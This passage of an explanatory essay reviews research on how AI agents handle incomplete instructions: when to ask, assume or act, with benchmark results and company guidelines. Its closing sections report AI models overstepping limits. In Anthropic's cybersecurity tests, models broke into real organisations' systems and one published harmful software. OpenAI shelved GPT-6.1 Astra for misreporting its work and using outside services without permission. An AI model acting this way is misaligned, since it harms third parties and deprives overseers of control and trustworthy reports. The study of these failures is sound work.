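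An AI model then made similar changes to questions from three collections, and the researchers checked its work. They tested the method on the real pairs by asking another model to distinguish the first questions people had written from the artificial ones. It was right 58% of the time in one trial and 54% in another, compared with 50% for guessing, so the artificial deletions resembled real omissions fairly closely.

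Another model scored each answer against the points that a good answer to the complete question should cover. The table below shows the results for ResearchQA, a collection of scholarly questions. The last three columns are for questions with all the important details removed.

| Agent | Score, complete question | Without scope | With vague terms | With all details removed | Asked | Assumed | Unaware |
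|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.791 | 0.615 | 0.565 | 0.294 | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.610 | 0.466 | 0.449 | 0.215 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi | 0.840 | 0.681 | 0.624 | 0.334 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

Wen and colleagues conclude that the agents that did best on complete questions were generally more sensitive to omissions, because their scores fell further. But on ResearchQA all three agents lost between 60% and 65% of their original scores, so the better agents' scores fell further mostly because they started higher. The scores also don't measure how well a human researcher would have done on the same incomplete questions.

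The agents' citations didn't get significantly worse. One question was about using the drug tranexamic acid to control bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the question no longer mentioned the operation, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Checking whether the citations support the claims won't reveal that an answer is about the wrong patients.

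Stated assumptions were more common in another collection, DeepResearch Bench, where DR Tulu stated one in 51% of its responses to the least detailed questions. Stating an assumption didn't reliably improve the answer. In three of the four types of incomplete question, scores fell further when agents stated an assumption than when they seemed unaware of the gap. The assumptions may not have caused the larger drop, because agents may notice a gap mainly when it is serious. A stated assumption still helps readers see at once that the agent has answered a different question.

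### Why some gaps are harmless

If a request doesn't name the file to use, an agent may find it by looking in the folder. It can't find the name the user wanted for a new file in the same way. Pu and colleagues had an AI model estimate this difference before they deleted anything. They gave each detail a priority equal to

criticality × (1 − guessability)

Each factor could be 0, 0.5 or 1. An input file scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 if choosing the wrong one would ruin the result but the agent might discover the right one. An output filename that matters as much but can't be discovered scores 1. The estimates only helped to select deletions, which were later classed as benign or not based on agents' attempts.

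Models fill other gaps by following common practice. Yang and colleagues tested 60 requirements that users might have for trip advice, product descriptions and explanations of code. In 41% of cases, models met a requirement at least 98% of the time even when the instructions left it out. The share was 71% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 23% for those that applied in particular circumstances, such as warning travellers about the weather. A manager can therefore expect an assistant to lay out an itinerary sensibly without being told, but should state a requirement that matters only on some trips.

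An agent's answer sometimes covers the intended case even when the question leaves it out. Wen and colleagues removed the words "moderate-to-severe" from a question about how a drug treats eczema. The answer from the agent DR Tulu still discussed severe cases, and its score stayed at 1.0.

Running a task several times is the best way to tell whether a gap in the instructions is harmless, because one success may be luck. Huang and colleagues found that agents given ambiguous goals succeeded in at least one of three runs in 40% of cases, but in all three in only 11%. Even three successes are weak evidence, because an agent that guesses correctly 80% of the time will do so three times in a row about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

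A gap in the instructions that is harmless with one model may also become harmful with the next. Yang and colleagues found that for 6% of unstated requirements, the rate at which models met them fell by more than 20% between successive versions. Such drops were nearly twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. One update of GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to write skimmable text unless the instructions asked for it. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so these percentages are out of date, but developers still change their models' default behaviour.

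### How people write requests

Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, studied the first requests in 718 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. In 88% of these requests, the programmer only stated the problem, sometimes with minor extras such as a link or a date. In two standard tests of coding agents, 7% of the tasks were that sparse.

Kim and colleagues then rewrote 381 of the test tasks to contain about as much information as real requests. The success rates of seven models fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points, with DeepSeek V4 Pro falling from 53.9% to 45.9%. These losses are a better guide to everyday coding than those in LHAW, because they come from matching what programmers leave out instead of selecting harmful deletions.

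Some missing details mattered more than others. For requests to fix a bug, removing the description of the desired behaviour lowered success by 8 points. Removing the steps to reproduce the bug and the details of the computer system made no measurable difference on average. For requests to add a feature, removing the reason for wanting it lowered success by 3.4 points, although the loss was statistically clear for only one of the four models in that comparison. This result gives some support to the military practice of stating a purpose, which Shattuck's experiment could not do. Only about 5% of real requests included the desired behaviour or the reason. Formal wording made no consistent difference.

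A short request can still be complete if the agent already has the background it needs. In the software project described in *Codified Context* (2026), agents received standing documents about the code before they started, and over 80% of the 2,801 human requests were 100 words or shorter. Programmers also correct agents as they go. *SWE-chat* (2026), the collection from which Kim and colleagues took their requests, classifies sessions by user behavior. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and corrects the agent's work in detail, rather than the "vague requester", who leaves decisions to the agent. Experiments that allow only one message leave out these corrections, so they probably exaggerate how much is lost to incomplete instructions by the end of a real session.

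### Whether newer models lose less

Comparing results across studies can't show whether more capable models handle incomplete instructions better, because the tasks and deletions differ. Huang and colleagues tested models from mid-2026 and still found large losses. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with complete instructions but the lowest averages when something was missing. The larger DeepSeek model also did worse than the smaller one on incomplete instructions, partly because it ran out of time more often. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, every model, strong or weak, lost between 10% and 16% of its original success rate. None of these studies tested the most capable models of late 2026.

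A more capable agent should fill some gaps better, because it can search more files and knows more about common practice. But it can't work out a preference that the manager has never expressed and no document records, so it will still have to ask or guess.

### What longer instructions cost

Trying to prevent gaps by writing down everything she can think of takes a manager time and can make an AI agent less likely to follow any particular instruction. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models on short essays with 10 to 160 rules, such as words to include or avoid. With 80 rules, no model wrote an essay that followed them all.

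Requiring a model to follow every rule is a strict standard. A model that followed each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all of them in fewer than 2% of its essays. The share of rules followed also falls as rules are added, but more slowly. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews a 2025 test in which models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. The best of 20 models included 68% of them. In another test, requirements accumulated over a long conversation. Repeating them all at the end raised the share that models met by 22 percentage points, so part of the difficulty was finding the requirements again.

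Instructions can also conflict. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) attributes much of the decline to particular pairs of instructions that interfere with each other, rather than to models forgetting instructions at random. Rewriting the instructions once to address this improved the weakest model's performance by 11 percentage points but made little difference to strong models.

These drawbacks are small for an ordinary request. The manager's brief for Lisbon had five lines, far fewer than the 80 rules at which every model failed, and the unhelpful details in Kim and colleagues' bug reports didn't lower success. The drawbacks matter more for the standing instructions a company gives an agent for every task, which can grow by a line after each mistake.

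Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on stated requirements fell by as much as 19% as they added more requirements to the same instructions. They then tried an automatic method that chose which requirements to state and left out those the model already met. It shortened the instructions by 43%, and the model followed them better than instructions from standard methods. A company can do something similar by removing a line from its standing instructions, running the same tasks several times, and putting the line back if the results get worse. It would need to repeat the test when it changes models.

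## Deciding whether to ask or to choose

Even when a manager writes her request carefully, part of it will sometimes have two possible meanings. Her assistant can ask which one she meant, choose the likelier one, or choose it and tell her so. The best option depends on how likely a wrong guess is, how much damage it would do, and how much an interruption would disrupt her.

### What a question is worth

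Suppose the manager writes, "Book the team into the hotel we used last time." The company has sent people to Lisbon twice this year, to different hotels, and the assistant is 70% sure that the manager means the one by the river. Measured in minutes of her time, the right booking is worth 10 and the wrong one is worth -5, because the rate is non-refundable.

If the assistant books the river hotel without asking, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 minutes. If the assistant asks first, the booking will be right and worth 10 minutes, minus the time the question takes from the manager. Asking is therefore better if it takes her less than 4.5 minutes, including the time she needs to get back to what she was doing.

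More generally, let p be the probability of the likelier reading, R the value of acting on the right reading, W the value of acting on the wrong one, and c the cost of asking. Acting is worth pR + (1 − p)W, and asking is worth R − c. Asking is better when

c < (1 − p)(R − W)

The right-hand side is the chance of a wrong guess multiplied by the difference it makes.

Now suppose both hotels allow free cancellation. If the assistant guesses wrong, the manager replies "The other one" and the assistant rebooks, which leaves her with a net value of 9 minutes. Acting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7 minutes, so asking is better only if the question takes up less than 0.3 minutes of her time, or 18 seconds. Few people can read a message, answer it and return to their work that quickly.

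"Ask whenever you are unsure" is a poor rule because the assistant is equally unsure in both cases, but asking is not equally worthwhile. A two-minute question is worth asking until the assistant is about 87% sure if the rate is non-refundable, but it is not worth asking even when the assistant is only 50% sure if cancellation is free.

If a mistake would be bad enough, the alternative to asking is to do nothing. Suppose the wrong booking would waste 30 minutes of the manager's time. Guessing would then lose 2 minutes on average, so without an answer the assistant should not book, and the question is worth the full 10 minutes.

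*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question for any number of readings and actions. It is the expected value of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected value of the best action now. A question therefore has no value if no answer to it could change the delegate's action. In the paper's example, an agent is choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveller prefers would reveal a preference but would not help the agent choose, while asking about the arrival deadline might settle the matter.

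The manager's answer can also be wrong. If she remembers the right hotel only 90% of the time, her answer is worth 3 minutes instead of 4.5. At 70%, it is worth nothing, because the assistant's own guess is just as good.

The hardest number for the delegate to estimate is p. An assistant who is 95% sure, but should be only 70% sure, will value the first question at 45 seconds and not ask it. Self-interest can also make the estimate too high, since an assistant who would enjoy staying by the river has a motive to feel certain that the manager meant the river hotel.

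### Stating an assumption and carrying on

Instead of asking, the assistant can book the river hotel and write, "I took 'last time' to mean the trip in May." The note is useful when the manager can still correct a mistake but might not notice it otherwise. Suppose that, without a note, she would notice one wrong booking in five too late to cancel it, and would then lose 5 minutes. Suppose the note takes her 6 seconds to read and always leads her to catch a mistake, and a question would take 2 minutes of her time.

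| Situation | Choose silently | Choose and state the assumption | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable rate | 5.5 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| Free cancellation, she notices every mistake | 9.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| Free cancellation, she overlooks one mistake in five | 8.9 | 9.6 | 8.0 |

If the rate is non-refundable, she can learn from the note what went wrong but can't get the money back. The assistant could announce the booking before paying and go ahead unless she objects, as in command by negation. While it waits, it could do work that is useful for either hotel, such as collecting passport details. Both the note and the announcement work only if she reads them.

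### When an answer comes too late

If the manager actually wanted a video call, telling the assistant before any booking saves the whole cost of the trip. Telling the assistant after six people have non-refundable tickets saves much less. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as a limit:

value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

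C(t) is the share of actions so far that depended on the missing detail. Gulati and colleagues expected it to rise quickly when the goal was missing, because nearly every action depends on the goal. They expected it to rise more slowly when an input was missing, such as the list of travellers, because the delegate can do some of the work without it.

They tested this on 84 of the shortened tasks that Pu and colleagues had made: 36 that used online tools (MCP-Atlas), 30 from a simulated office (TheAgentCompany) and 18 software repairs (SWE-Bench Pro). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all three kinds, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only the online-tool tasks.

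The agents could not ask questions. Instead, the researchers sent them the missing detail after a set number of actions, for example 10% or 50% of what the same model had needed with complete instructions. In other runs, the agents had the detail from the start or never received it. The table gives the share of cases in which an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts.

| Missing detail | From the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
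|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, online tools | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, online tools | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, software repair | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, software repair | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarifying a goal loses nearly all its value after 10% of the work is done, while clarifying an input keeps its value until about halfway. The first row supports the conclusion about goals. Supplying the goal at 10% raised success by 38 percentage points, but supplying it at 30% raised success by only 10 points, and at 70% it made no difference.

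The conclusion about inputs is weaker. With online tools, supplying an input at 10% added 13 points, but supplying it at 30% or 50% added only 3. A 3-point gain is about one of the 28 combinations of task and model in that row.

Late answers helped much more in software repair. Even when an answer came 90% of the way through the task, clarifying the goal added 25 points and clarifying the input added 12, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code it has already written. Timing made little difference in the office tasks because they were so hard that agents succeeded in at most 29% of cases even with complete instructions.

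The tasks with online tools took between 6 and 20 actions, so the earliest message, sent after 10% of the work, arrived after the first or second action. The result is a good reason to confirm the goal before starting, but it doesn't show that a delegate on a three-month project can safely wait nine days.

Gulati and colleagues also let three of the models ask questions whenever they chose, in 100 office sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and on average its first question came 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If the pattern for goals holds in longer tasks, any of these questions that were about goals came too late to help much.

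### Noticing that there is something to ask

A delegate can't ask about a gap it hasn't noticed, and some gaps become visible only during the work. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built a test around such gaps. They put three to five gaps in each of 150 software repairs and 150 database queries. Some details were missing, such as how short a "quick pit stop" in a motor race has to be. Others were ambiguous or contradictory, as in a request about schools in northern California that named schools in the south.

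Agents could put questions to a simulated person. If a question concerned one of the gaps, the agent received the missing detail, and otherwise it received only the words "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues measured recall, the share of gaps that an agent's questions resolved, and precision, the share of its questions that concerned a gap. They combined the two in a score called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

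An agent can't get a high score by asking about everything. If it resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, it has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, so it scores 14.5%.

| Model and task | Success with complete information | Success when it has to ask | Gaps resolved | Questions about a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
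| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

Success fell so steeply partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. An agent that independently resolves each gap 61% of the time will resolve all four in a task only 14% of the time. The recall figures are a better guide to how often agents notice that something is missing. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

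An agent can notice a gap and still not ask about it. An AI model sorted more than 3,600 failed attempts by cause. In 45% of the Claude Opus 4.6 failures that it labelled "alignment", the agent acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

When Trinh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the descriptions of the database tasks without access to the databases, it resolved 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore. This complicates the advice to ask early, because a delegate that asks all its questions before looking at anything will miss most of the gaps. It is better to explore first without changing anything, then ask, then commit. The assistant might look up the two earlier trips and check that both hotels have rooms, then ask the manager which one she meant before paying for either.

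Developers can't use HiL-Bench to find out whether an agent asks too often in ordinary work, because Trinh and colleagues kept only gaps that the agent could not fill by searching or guessing, so asking was always right. In practice, many gaps are like the choice of airline, which the manager is happy to leave to the delegate.

### Training agents to ask

Developers can use reinforcement learning to train agents to ask better questions. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely, so the result depends on what the developers reward.

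Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B by giving it 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and deducting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. Under this scoring, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of being about a real gap. A final reward for the share of gaps found lowers that threshold. The training improved recall, precision and success on new tasks, and practice on databases also helped with software. The penalty for an irrelevant question did not depend on how busy the person might be.

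CLEAT comes closest to measuring the value of a question. It runs the agent several times from the same point in a task after making it ask a particular question, and several times without making it ask. The question's estimated value is the average score from the first set of runs minus the average from the second. This value is zero if the agent would have done equally well without being made to ask, even if the answer was informative.

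A small additional model, the controller, learns to predict this difference, and the agent asks only when the prediction is positive. CLEAT's agent, built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, scored 64% on a travel-planning test, compared with 50% for the next best method. On a test of judging whether an instruction needs clarifying, it was right 84% of the time, compared with 77%.

The experiments also compared CLEAT's predictions with a rule that favoured the questions that revealed the most about the user. Guiding the training by that rule lowered scores by 3.3 points on airline tasks and 2.0 points on telecommunications tasks, compared with no guidance. CLEAT's predictions did better than the rule in all six settings tested. Asking informative questions may have used up turns that the agent needed for the task.

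CLEAT's threshold of zero makes sense only if the task score includes a penalty for taking up the person's time. Otherwise, the agent will ask a question whenever it expects even a slight improvement from the answer. The method also requires replaying the same conversation many times, which is easy with a simulated user but not with a real manager.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward two things separately in a method called CIGAsk. One of their examples is a question about a company's "operating loss carryforward amount" when the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. The first reward measures how much the user's reply helps a fixed copy of the model to predict the correct answer:

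reward = 0.3 × [log P(correct answer with the reply) − log P(correct answer without the reply)]

The second reward depends on whether the query was ambiguous. Asking about an ambiguous query adds 0.3, and failing to ask subtracts 0.3. Asking about a clear query also subtracts 0.3, while answering it directly adds nothing.

On questions about financial tables, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous queries and 26% of clear ones. An untrained model that could choose whether to ask did so on 33% of ambiguous queries and 41% of clear ones, which is worse than asking at random. The trained model's answers scored 0.795 for accuracy, compared with 0.581 for a model that had only learned from examples and never asked.

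Even so, a 26% rate of needless questions is high, because only about 16% of the queries in that dataset are ambiguous. In every 100 queries, the trained model would ask about 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones, so most of its questions would be unnecessary. The method also needs training data in which someone has marked the ambiguous queries.

Pranav M R and colleagues limited the number of questions a model could ask instead of penalising it for asking. They hid between 1 and 15 details from descriptions of photographs and let an 8-billion-parameter model ask as many questions as there were hidden details. Its reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in its final description, so wasting a question lost it a chance to recover a detail. With simulated users who answered every question, training raised that share from 28% to 78%.

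Training with impatient simulated users, who stopped answering at an unpredictable point, didn't improve the model's results, though the researchers had expected it to teach the model to ask its most valuable questions first. When tested with impatient users, the model trained this way recovered 66% of the details, and the one trained with patient users recovered 69%. When the trained models could decide when to stop, they asked fewer questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

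Pranav M R and colleagues then tested the model on 76 people, who each tried to reproduce six pictures by describing them and answering questions for as long as they liked. People answered an average of 2.81 questions per picture with the trained model and 4.90 with the untrained one, and the trained model's pictures were closer to the originals. Its questions were about 21 words longer, however, and the whole exchange averaged 267 words instead of 195. Each picture still took less time, 440 seconds compared with 534. Counting questions is therefore a poor way to measure the burden on users, and a developer should time the whole exchange.

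### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its AI model, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Anthropic published the current version in January 2026. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so offering only one would be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed, so rewriting the argument would be too liberal.

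Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to infer wishes that a person might not think to mention. A programmer who asks for help with a bug presumably wants to keep the same programming language. If Claude notices other bugs, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. Claude should ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity", but they also consider checking in more than necessary on simple tasks a fault.

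OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. The release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), lists five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. The revision clarifies how GPT should understand what people intend and use its judgement in unfamiliar situations. It also changes the guidance on controlling side effects and telling people about them.

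The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec included the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) wanted models to consider which actions depended on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask about them where appropriate. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI expects agents to fill in details that instructions leave out while keeping side effects under control. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that clarified what models should do about requests based on a false premise. An example would be a request to rebook a flight that the airline never cancelled.

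Both companies therefore want their models to serve the intention behind a request, fill in ordinary details and sometimes stop to ask, but they describe when to ask differently. "Genuine ambiguity" covers how uncertain the request is, but not how much a mistake would matter. A model need not ask which of two refundable hotels to book, even if the choice is genuinely ambiguous, but it should ask if it has a 5% doubt about which client's records to delete. Askell and Carlsmith deal with the stakes separately, by warning against severe or irreversible harm. OpenAI's wording from October 2025 starts from the action that depends on the assumption, so it leads more directly to considering what a mistake would do.

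Neither company's rules show how its models behave, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may fall short of its constitution. The HiL-Bench results suggest that both companies' models asked about too few of the gaps that mattered.

### Whether agents should ask more or less

The main argument for asking more questions is that agents have mostly erred by asking too little about serious gaps. On HiL-Bench, every model resolved fewer than two-thirds of these gaps. An agent that guesses silently also hides the gap from the manager, even when the guess is right.

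Pranav M R and colleagues add that asking returns a decision to the person it belongs to. They also suggest that an agent with no information about someone's preferences may be easier for others to influence. In earlier shopping experiments by some of them, small nudges strongly swayed many models when products had the same ratings and prices, but giving the models an explicit profile of the user suppressed this effect. An assistant who doesn't know what the manager cares about may likewise book whichever hotel has the most persuasive website.

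One reason to ask fewer questions is that they hand work back to the manager, as when she leaves the choice of hotel open and the assistant asks her about location, breakfast and price. Many questions are also unnecessary. On HiL-Bench, between 43% and 74% had nothing to do with a gap. A manager who gets too many questions may start answering without thinking, which would make her answers to the important ones less reliable too.

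A manager sometimes can't answer a delegate's question before she sees a result. The people who reproduced pictures had the target in front of them, but a manager may not realize she dislikes early flights until she reads the itinerary. When work is easy to redo, the delegate may learn more from showing her a draft than from asking a question. This argument is stronger for AI agents because they can often produce a second draft in minutes.

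When instructions leave gaps, agents should ask more about goals and, before taking a step that is hard to reverse, about anything that step depends on. They should ask less about details that the delegator will see and can easily change.

They can also ask several questions in one message. Suppose an interruption takes 1.5 minutes of the manager's time and each answer takes another half-minute. Three questions worth 1.2 minutes each are not worth asking separately, because each would take 2 minutes. Together they take 3 minutes and are worth 3.6, so the assistant should collect them and ask all three before booking anything.

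## Recognising the wrong level of specification and correcting it

A manager who writes a careful brief and answers every question may still discover during the trip that she gave the assistant too little or too much choice. Falcone and Castelfranchi expect this because delegators know only part of what matters about a task and a delegate. The action the manager asks for may be impossible, useless or self-defeating. It may endanger another of her goals, or there may be a better way to meet the same need.

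### Signs of a task that was too closed or too open

| What happens | Lisbon example | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| The delegate follows every step and the result is useless | The assistant books the named hotel after the client has moved the meeting across the city | Too closed |
| Work stops at the first surprise | The named train is full, and the assistant waits for instructions | Too closed |
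| The delegate's questions concern trivia | The assistant asks whether to reserve window or aisle seats | Too closed |
| The delegate reaches the result by means the delegator would have refused | The team arrives on an overnight coach | Too open |
| One part of a shared plan disrupts another | The assistant moves the team to a later train, and they miss a dinner that a colleague arranged | Too open |
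| The delegate breaks a clear limit | The assistant books a coach although the manager wrote "not by road" | The delegate ignored the request |

These signs can have other causes. An assistant may ask about seats because a previous manager punished initiative. A looser request will then change little until the new manager says which decisions the assistant can make. Stopping at a surprise is sometimes right, for example when the only replacement for a full train costs 300 euros more. Stopping suggests that the task was too closed when there was an obvious substitute, such as a train half an hour later at the same price.

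Before concluding that the assistant ignored a limit, the manager should check that her request stated the limit, that the assistant saw it, and that it had only one reasonable reading. "Keep the cost reasonable" can be read in many ways, so an expensive booking may show only that the wording was loose. Better wording can fix a missing or vague limit. But an assistant who disregards one clear limit may disregard the next, and the manager then needs a card limit, closer checks or a different assistant.

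### Conflicts with a delegate who wants to help

A delegate can cause trouble by trying to help more than the delegator asked. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish five levels of help. Suppose the manager has asked the assistant to book the eight o'clock train for the team.

- Literal help: the assistant books that train.
- Overhelp: the assistant books it and also orders taxis from the station.
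- Critical help: the assistant achieves the result in another way, for example with a flight that costs the same and arrives earlier.
- Critical overhelp: the assistant books the flight and orders taxis from the airport.
- Hyper-critical help: the assistant learns that the client's decision-maker will be away on Wednesday, and moves the whole trip to the following week. This neither carries out the action nor fully achieves the result, but serves an interest that the manager had overlooked.

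Delegators usually accept such help because the delegate means well and they have often allowed it, openly or tacitly, to take some initiative. Falcone and Castelfranchi find three sources of serious conflict that remain even when everyone has understood the request.

Without coordination, a sensible change can interfere with or duplicate another person's part of the plan. If a colleague has already hired a minibus, the assistant's taxis are a waste of money. The manager can prevent this by specifying only the details that others rely on. Specifying the arrival time would protect the colleague's dinner and still let the assistant choose the fare, hotel and means of travel.

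The parties may also disagree about what an action will achieve. The assistant might think a flight landing at half past seven on Wednesday gets the team to a nine o'clock meeting, while the manager remembers a two-hour queue at the airport. They want the same thing, so they need to compare what they know. The manager would be wrong to dictate the flight if the queue was a one-off and the assistant had checked.

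In the remaining kind of conflict, the delegate goes beyond its role. Suppose the assistant phones the client and moves the meeting to ten so that the team can sleep longer. Everyone may prefer the new time, but the manager can still object that only she deals with the client. A delegate can also exceed its role by doing less than it was asked, as when an assistant books four seats instead of six because two of the travellers seemed unnecessary. To settle such a conflict, the manager has to say who may decide what, because more detail about trains or hotels would not resolve it.

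### AI models that entered real systems during tests

Several incidents in 2026 raised the same questions about AI agents. Anthropic tests its Claude models' hacking abilities by asking them to break into a fictional company's computer and find hidden information. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes exercises in which models instead entered the systems of three real organisations. An assessment Anthropic published in September added a fourth incident, from January.

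The instructions specified the result, but not the method or which systems the model could touch. They also included a statement that the model had no internet access, which was false because someone had misconfigured the test machines. In July, Anthropic thought that clearly naming the systems in and out of scope would probably have kept the models off the internet.

For the September assessment, Anthropic tested this idea by replaying parts of the incidents with different information.

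| Model | What the researchers added | Result in the replays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Nothing | Never stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A reminder, just before its next action, that only the named systems were in scope | Stopped in 90% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Nothing | Acted on the real company's system in 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Evidence that the company was real and years old | Acted on it in 67% |
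| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | Acted on it in 23%, nearly always only to read |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A forceful prohibition in a message from the operator | Never acted on it |
| An unreleased research model | Permission to end an impossible task without penalty | Gave up every time, within four turns of losing its target |

Opus 4.7's task was too open. The model recognised the company was real but assumed the exercise included it because its name was almost the same as the fictional target's. Telling the model more about the company made no difference, but telling it that it had no permission did, so a tighter instruction would very likely have helped. Even so, a careful human tester would have asked before attacking a real company, and Opus 4.7 questioned its permission in only 1.5% of replays.

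The evidence on Mythos 5 is more mixed. The model published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The scope reminder worked well at first but lost more than half its effect within three turns. Each original run involved at least ten hours of work, so one line at the start might have had little influence by the end. But the replays began when the model was already heading towards the harmful act, and a limit in the original instructions might have led it to a different plan.

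Other evidence suggests that a clear limit would not have been enough for Mythos 5. Anthropic later built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, and the models often crossed that limit. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These rates probably overstate how often this would happen in ordinary use, since an automated tester was designed to provoke bad behaviour. The models also tended to say, correctly, that the exercise was a simulation.

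Correcting the false statement about the internet might not have been enough either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took unauthorised actions.

The tasks in the other two incidents had a different fault. They left the choice of means too open while giving the models too little freedom to stop. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, so neither could succeed by permitted means. The Opus 4.6 version tried to end the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run, and also broke into systems that belonged to someone else. The replays with the research model suggest that a working way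 to report failure would have prevented much of the harm, just as the clinical-trial agent needed permission to report a shortfall.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, largely because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and were reckless in pursuing the task. It also said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements. A manager can make the same mistake by asking only the assistant why a trip went wrong.

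### A model that went beyond its assigned tasks

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported two reasons from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also did worse than its predecessor on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", because it pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, also describes the model going beyond the request without checking back.

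Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that the model didn't follow instructions in internal tests. Whether tighter instructions would have helped depends on whether the test instructions covered permission. If they didn't mention it, they were too open for this model, and adding "Ask before using any outside service" might have prevented some of the problems. If they already required permission, the model ignored a clear limit. Gangwar's account points to the second explanation for at least some of the failures.

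OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The next version was more capable of finishing difficult tasks alone but worse at staying within scope. A company that has learned how much freedom suits one model therefore can't assume that the same instructions will suit its successor. It would be safer to start again with narrower permissions.

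### Changing the level during the work

A delegator who notices during the task that the level of specification is wrong can make five kinds of change to the arrangement. Each depends on her knowing something while she can still act on it.

| Change | Lisbon example | What the manager needs to know in time |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the work | The client postpones the meeting, and she halts the bookings | Which payments the assistant has yet to make |
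| Take over | She books the last hotel rooms herself | What the assistant has already booked |
| Correct the task | She changes the destination to Porto | Which arrangements depend on Lisbon |
| Specify more or less | She names a train after seeing a poor shortlist, or lets the assistant choose after seeing a good one | How the assistant is choosing |
| Repair the result | She has the assistant rebook two people who have tickets for the wrong day | That the dates are wrong, while seats remain |

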